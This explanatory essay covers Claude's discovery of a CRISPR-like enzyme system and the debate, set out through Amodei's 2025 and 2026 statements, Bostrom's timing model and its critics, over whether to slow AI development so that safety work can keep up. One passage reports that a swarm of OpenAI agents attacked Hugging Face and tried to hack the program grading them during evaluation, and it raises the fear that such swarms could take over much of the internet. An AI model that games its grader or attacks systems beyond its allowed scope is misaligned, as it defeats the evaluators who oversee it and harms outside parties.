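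Anthropic has been buying expertise in the later stages too. R&D World (2026) reports that in April it paid roughly $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person company whose software helps plan clinical trials as well as design molecules.

The result that attracted the most attention came on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced DNA repeats, much like the repeats that first drew biologists to CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

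*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which scientists asked Claude to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. AI agents, which are copies of Claude that carry out tasks, then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. They examined about 200,000 clusters of enzymes and sent 19 reports to the scientists. An agent made the discovery during a side investigation, when it noticed the repeats in the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

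In the laboratory, the scientists found that the cell copies the repeats into a set of short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on those RNAs. Fox Business described the system as a possible new gene-editing mechanism, but that is a guess based on its resemblance to systems that can cut, copy or paste DNA. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, has set a higher standard of evidence. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that her team used a new platform to design an enzyme unlike any known one and then showed that it cuts DNA.

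Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article in *Media Monitor* (2026), one of them argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Ricks endorsed the post. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that CRISPR itself began with somebody noticing an unusual repeat. Both are right, but 25 years passed between noticing CRISPR's repeats and using them, so a lot of work can remain after the first observation.

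Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the same pattern. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with it. Anthropic denies that it had. If the denial is correct, Claude matched a team of specialists in less than a day, which is good evidence that it can speed up this kind of search. But if Mestre's team found the pattern first, they could have published it at least as early as Claude's finding became public.

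Any treatment based on ART is far off. Researchers would have to learn what the system does, find that it can edit genes, adapt it to human cells and choose a disease to treat. CRISPR took about 11 years to get from the second step to an approved medicine. If researchers completed the first two steps for ART by the end of 2026 and then moved at the same pace, the first patients would receive an ART treatment in 2037.

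## What the story implies about the speed of AI development

If AI can speed up cures at all, slowing AI development will delay some of them. In July 2025, Amodei cited his father's death to show that he knows this.

Amodei was answering people who call him a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in disaster. In The Singju Post's transcript of his interview with Kantrowitz, he says the label makes him very angry because the people who use it claim he wants to slow things down. Having lost his father, he thinks he understands the urgency better than almost anyone. He thinks some of the people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter are full of adrenaline and have little sense of what the technology could do for others.

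Yet he also said he had warned about AI's dangers more than anyone else in the industry. He gave those warnings, he explained, "so that we don't have to slow down". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People die because cures arrive late, and AI could bring the cures sooner.
2. A bad enough accident, or a loss of control over AI systems, would forfeit those cures.
3. Safety work makes such an outcome less likely.
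4. So anyone who wants the cures should also want the safety work.

The second step is true for at least two reasons. In the worst case, an accident would kill the patients along with everyone else. A smaller accident could lead governments to shut down useful research for years.

This is an argument for safety work, and it becomes an argument about speed only if the safety work can't keep up. In 2025 Amodei thought it could keep up. He said that if models got a few years ahead while the techniques for steering them stayed the same, he would be "advocating for us to slow down a lot". He added that one company's restraint would not stop its competitors or America's adversaries.

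### The same story in a call to slow down

Fourteen months later he decided that safety work was falling behind. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he mentioned his father's death again and added that he had survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. A few paragraphs later, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

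Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

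So Amodei could reach his 2026 conclusion without giving up his 2025 argument. He had said in advance what would change his mind, and he then judged that something close to it had happened. That is to his credit, though outsiders can dispute his judgement.

At the Nasdaq opening, Amodei turned this conclusion into a pledge. According to the full wording in webindia123's *Dario Amodei says Anthropic will not bend to business, political pressure* (2026), Anthropic must be confident that its systems are safe and that they "will remain under human control". On CNBC, he gave an idea of what this meant in practice by using the comparison of a car that can go 200 miles an hour but that Anthropic drives at 90. Huamani reports that the driver used to go at 60 and that the company uses the surplus for "building the model in the right way".

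Ninety is slower than 200 but still faster than 60. Suppose a cure would take ten years at the old speed of 60, and that medicine speeds up exactly as much as AI does, though it wouldn't because trials take time. The cure would take six years and eight months at 90, and three years at 200. A patient who needs it would wait three years and eight months longer because Anthropic chose 90, which is about as long as the gap between Riccardo Amodei's death and the better treatment.

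The choice may still be right, but it costs that patient as much as the same delay in a laboratory would.

### A break-even point

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many people it costs and how much danger it removes. The cost-of-delay formula gives the first number for a single disease, but for all of medicine the figure has to be a guess. Suppose that delaying powerful AI by a year costs 30 million lives, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay then saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

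30 million / 8 billion = 0.00375,

or 0.375 percentage points. A year that cuts the risk from 5% to 4.5% passes this test, since it saves 40 million lives on average. A year that cuts it from 5% to 4.9% saves only 8 million and fails.

About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so the guess of 30 million assumes that AI would prevent almost half of all deaths as soon as it arrived. That is very optimistic, given the doubts about medical timelines. If a year's delay led to 5 million deaths instead, the break-even point would be about 0.06 percentage points.

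People who think the risk is substantial will consider 0.375 points a small reduction to require. But someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should reject the delay, because even eliminating the risk would save only 8 million lives.

The result also depends on the catastrophe being enormous. If the worst plausible accident killed 80 million people, still one of the deadliest events in history, the delay would have to lower its probability by 37.5 percentage points. Counting deaths alone, the takeover of the internet that Amodei described would hardly justify a year's delay. The case for slowing down depends mostly on the small chance of something far worse, or on the chance that a lesser disaster would set research back.

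Several things are missing from this calculation:

- **Life-years.** If each of the 30 million would have lived 20 more years, the delay costs 600 million life-years. A catastrophe that kills 8 billion people with 40 years left on average costs 320 billion. The break-even point falls to about 0.19 points, so delay is easier to justify.
- **Future generations.** If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards. Counting just one later generation of 8 billion halves the original figure, and counting many makes it tiny.
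- **Other dangers.** Advanced AI might protect people from engineered diseases or war. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high relative to the others. If a year without advanced AI carried a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe that AI would have prevented, the break-even point would rise to 0.475 points.
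- **Who bears the risk.** The sick gain most from speed, while a catastrophe would also kill healthy people who never agreed to the gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

The calculation also assumes that someone can delay AI for everyone, which Anthropic can't do. If Anthropic waits a year and its rivals carry on, cures may be delayed by only a month, which on the same assumptions would result in 2.5 million deaths. But waiting would also reduce the risk by less, and if a less careful company took the lead, the risk could increase.

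### Bostrom's risky operation

The most detailed published analysis of this trade-off is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work made many people worry about AI. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery. The patient might die during the operation, but without it he will certainly die of the disease. Comparing AI to Russian roulette leaves out the fact that everyone alive is already going to die.

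Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would end ageing, leaving everyone with the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching lengthens the average life when

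(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That number applies only if the alternative is to wait forever, so it is not an argument against waiting a year or two. It also assumes that superintelligence would end ageing. If superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33%. Curing diseases like Riccardo's is closer to the 20-year case.

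Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Waiting costs lives but gives researchers time to make AI safer. On his simplest assumptions, it pays to keep waiting as long as the risk *r* falls each year by more than

*m*₀(1 − *r*) − *m*₁,

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch and *m*₁ is the chance afterwards. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shortest when safety work is either very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

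One of his simplifications makes the model's best wait too short. He sets the yearly death rate, *m*₀, at 1 in 40, to match the 40 years people have left. In a world of 8 billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million that his own daily figure implies. The real chance of dying is low for most people now and rises as they age. The table shows the best wait with each death rate, if safety work halves the risk from AI every year.

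| Risk if launched today | Best wait, 2.5% dying each year | Best wait, 0.8% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 80% | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |

With the realistic death rate, the best wait is almost two years longer in every row. That still doesn't justify waiting decades, so Bostrom's broader conclusion holds.

In his more elaborate models, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Safety researchers would learn most during the pause because they could finally study the real system. Amodei makes a similar point in the September essay, where he says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says today's models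 are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had summarised Bostrom's paper seven months before that essay, in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He took from it that slowing down might make sense "at the very end of the exponential", but is risky.

A pause between building an AI and using it may come too late if the AI can do serious harm before anyone releases it. Bostrom treats the launch as the dangerous moment, but the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while they were under evaluation.

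Bostrom also considers what happens when developers can test a system's safety. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed date. Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary" has the same form, which is a point in its favour. But Bostrom assumes that tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Such tests would be far too crude to show whether another year had lowered the risk by 0.375 percentage points. They also help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

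### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Much of the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about this choice. Jan Kulveit objects that even existing people want more than long, healthy lives. They want their children to do well and the world to go on, and some want to live in a world they understand. As Kulveit reads it, the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a social planner decide when to operate.

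Another commenter said the assumptions guarantee the answer, because if only the present generation counts, and only AI can make it nearly immortal, then of course it should gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more plausible position. He also thinks governments come closer to serving current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

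That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the paper. Most people care at least somewhat whether humanity continues, and even a little concern matters a lot when the possible loss is every future generation.

Others pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's comparison of long life with sudden death omits these outcomes, and including them would strengthen the case for caution.

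Several commenters asked why Bostrom gave so little space to medical progress without superintelligence, and this is the reply that matters most for Amodei's story. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, and that AI short of superintelligence might help produce it. If so, slowing the most advanced models would cause fewer deaths than the simple calculation assumes. The AI-designed drug with the strongest results in patients by late 2026 came from specialised software, and that work could continue even if general models like Claude were slowed down.

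### Faster, slower or not at all

People who want faster development can argue that deaths from disease are certain, while nobody can measure how much safety a year's delay would add. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or push the work to less careful countries. Computers could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban, and patients waiting for cures would never get them.

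Some of Amodei's critics also distrust his reasons. Big Technology quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as saying Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this an outrageous lie. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing". Panic can lead to bad laws, but whether a warning is alarmist depends on how large the danger is, which is in dispute.

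On the other side, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. He doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks it will take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so the United States can't do it alone. If China refused a deal, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori, writing for the campaign group ControlAI, adds that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because restricting its use isn't enough.

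Someone can support a halt and still care about the sick. On the invented figures, a five-year halt would lead to 150 million deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of disaster by 1.875 percentage points to save as many lives. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 20%, and that five years could halve it, would expect the halt to save 800 million lives on average. The main weakness of this argument is that a halt might not hold. If one government cheated, just as many patients would die and the world would be only a little safer.

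Amodei proposes a course between these two. He wants outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published eleven days after the Nasdaq speech, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that the risks can become very small with the right choices. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed AI could be built safely.

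This addresses the problem of the lone company better than his 2025 position did, because most of the slowing would be joint. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies backed the call within days. Lifland calls the second essay a step in the right direction, but if he is right that making the risk very small takes many years, a year or two of slower progress won't achieve what Amodei hopes for.

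Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says Amodei mostly asserts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough, and has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. There is some truth in this. Amodei's record gives him some standing to make the judgement, but nobody yet has a record with systems more capable than people.

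### Coxon and the critics of Anthropic's pace

The September essay came days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huamani reports Coxon's warning that some people working on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and describes Amodei's essay as a response. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, also connects the two. Amodei attributed his change of mind to events of the previous few months. Both accounts could be true if Coxon influenced the timing of the essay more than Amodei's views.

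Coxon's word "gambling" is close to a comparison Amodei has rejected since at least 2025. Amodei says building AI isn't like rolling dice with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds through how they train, test and release each model. He is right, but developers are still gambling even if they can improve the odds, and Coxon objects that the gamble also puts everyone else's lives at risk.

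Outside evidence suggests that Anthropic had been moving quickly. In November the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) found that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work. If 60 miles an hour stands for the earlier speed, the new speed was 120, well above the 90 Amodei mentioned two weeks later. His figures were only an analogy, and METR may have been measuring a period before much of the pacing began. Still, outsiders need a way to measure the company's speed to check whether it keeps a promise to drive at 90.

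On 18 November, the day before the listing, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so signing didn't necessarily mean supporting a halt.

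Amodei's pledge at Nasdaq the next morning and his second essay are both relevant to these charges, whether or not he meant them as a reply. In the essay he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He defends the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract recruits and customers. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and says the company has begun to follow the proposed rules voluntarily.

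A law would answer the charge of racing better than a promise would, because it would also bind Anthropic's rivals. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic needs to lead before the law exists. Amodei says the race to the top works better for a leader but still works to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz focuses on this. If second place also works, Anthropic could slow down further and keep much of its good influence. Amodei's best answer is probably that a company far behind has little to offer recruits and customers, and their choices are what its rivals notice. But that is a reason to stay close to the front, not necessarily to lead.

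### A founder who gains from the story

Amodei became much richer on the day he told the story. Huamani, citing Forbes, puts his fortune at just over $14 billion before the IPO and $22.7 billion by that afternoon. He and the other founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, though they aren't obliged to. He was also selling some of his own stock, and a moving story about cures makes it easier to like the company and its product.

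Critics had raised Amodei's conflict of interest before. Quartz said an earlier warning of his came from "a podium built out of venture capital". Lawfare noted that he has "skin in the game" and recommended some scepticism, but still found his views worth attention.

However, his interest could lead him to make opposing claims about AI. His promises of cures are advertising. Critics say his warnings of disaster present Anthropic as the safe choice, and Huang suspects that he asks for limits to shut out competitors. Since self-interest could explain any of these statements, it doesn't help us decide which are true. Keeping his pledge to go slowly would also cost him money, because a rival might release a better model first.

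His motive matters much more where people have to take his word than where they can check his reasoning. Anyone can redo the break-even calculation and get 0.375 percentage points, and people do die when a cure comes late. But estimates of the risk, and of how much a year of safety work would reduce it, depend partly on what Anthropic knows about its own models. A founder has an incentive to be optimistic about both, perhaps without noticing it.

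Some of Anthropic's arrangements could help. EconoTimes describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, complains that the company wants Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. That is a drawback for shareholders, but it should make it easier for Amodei to resist business pressure, as he promised. It doesn't reduce the pressure from his own holdings. The embedded evaluators are a better check on that pressure, provided they can publish findings Anthropic would rather keep private.
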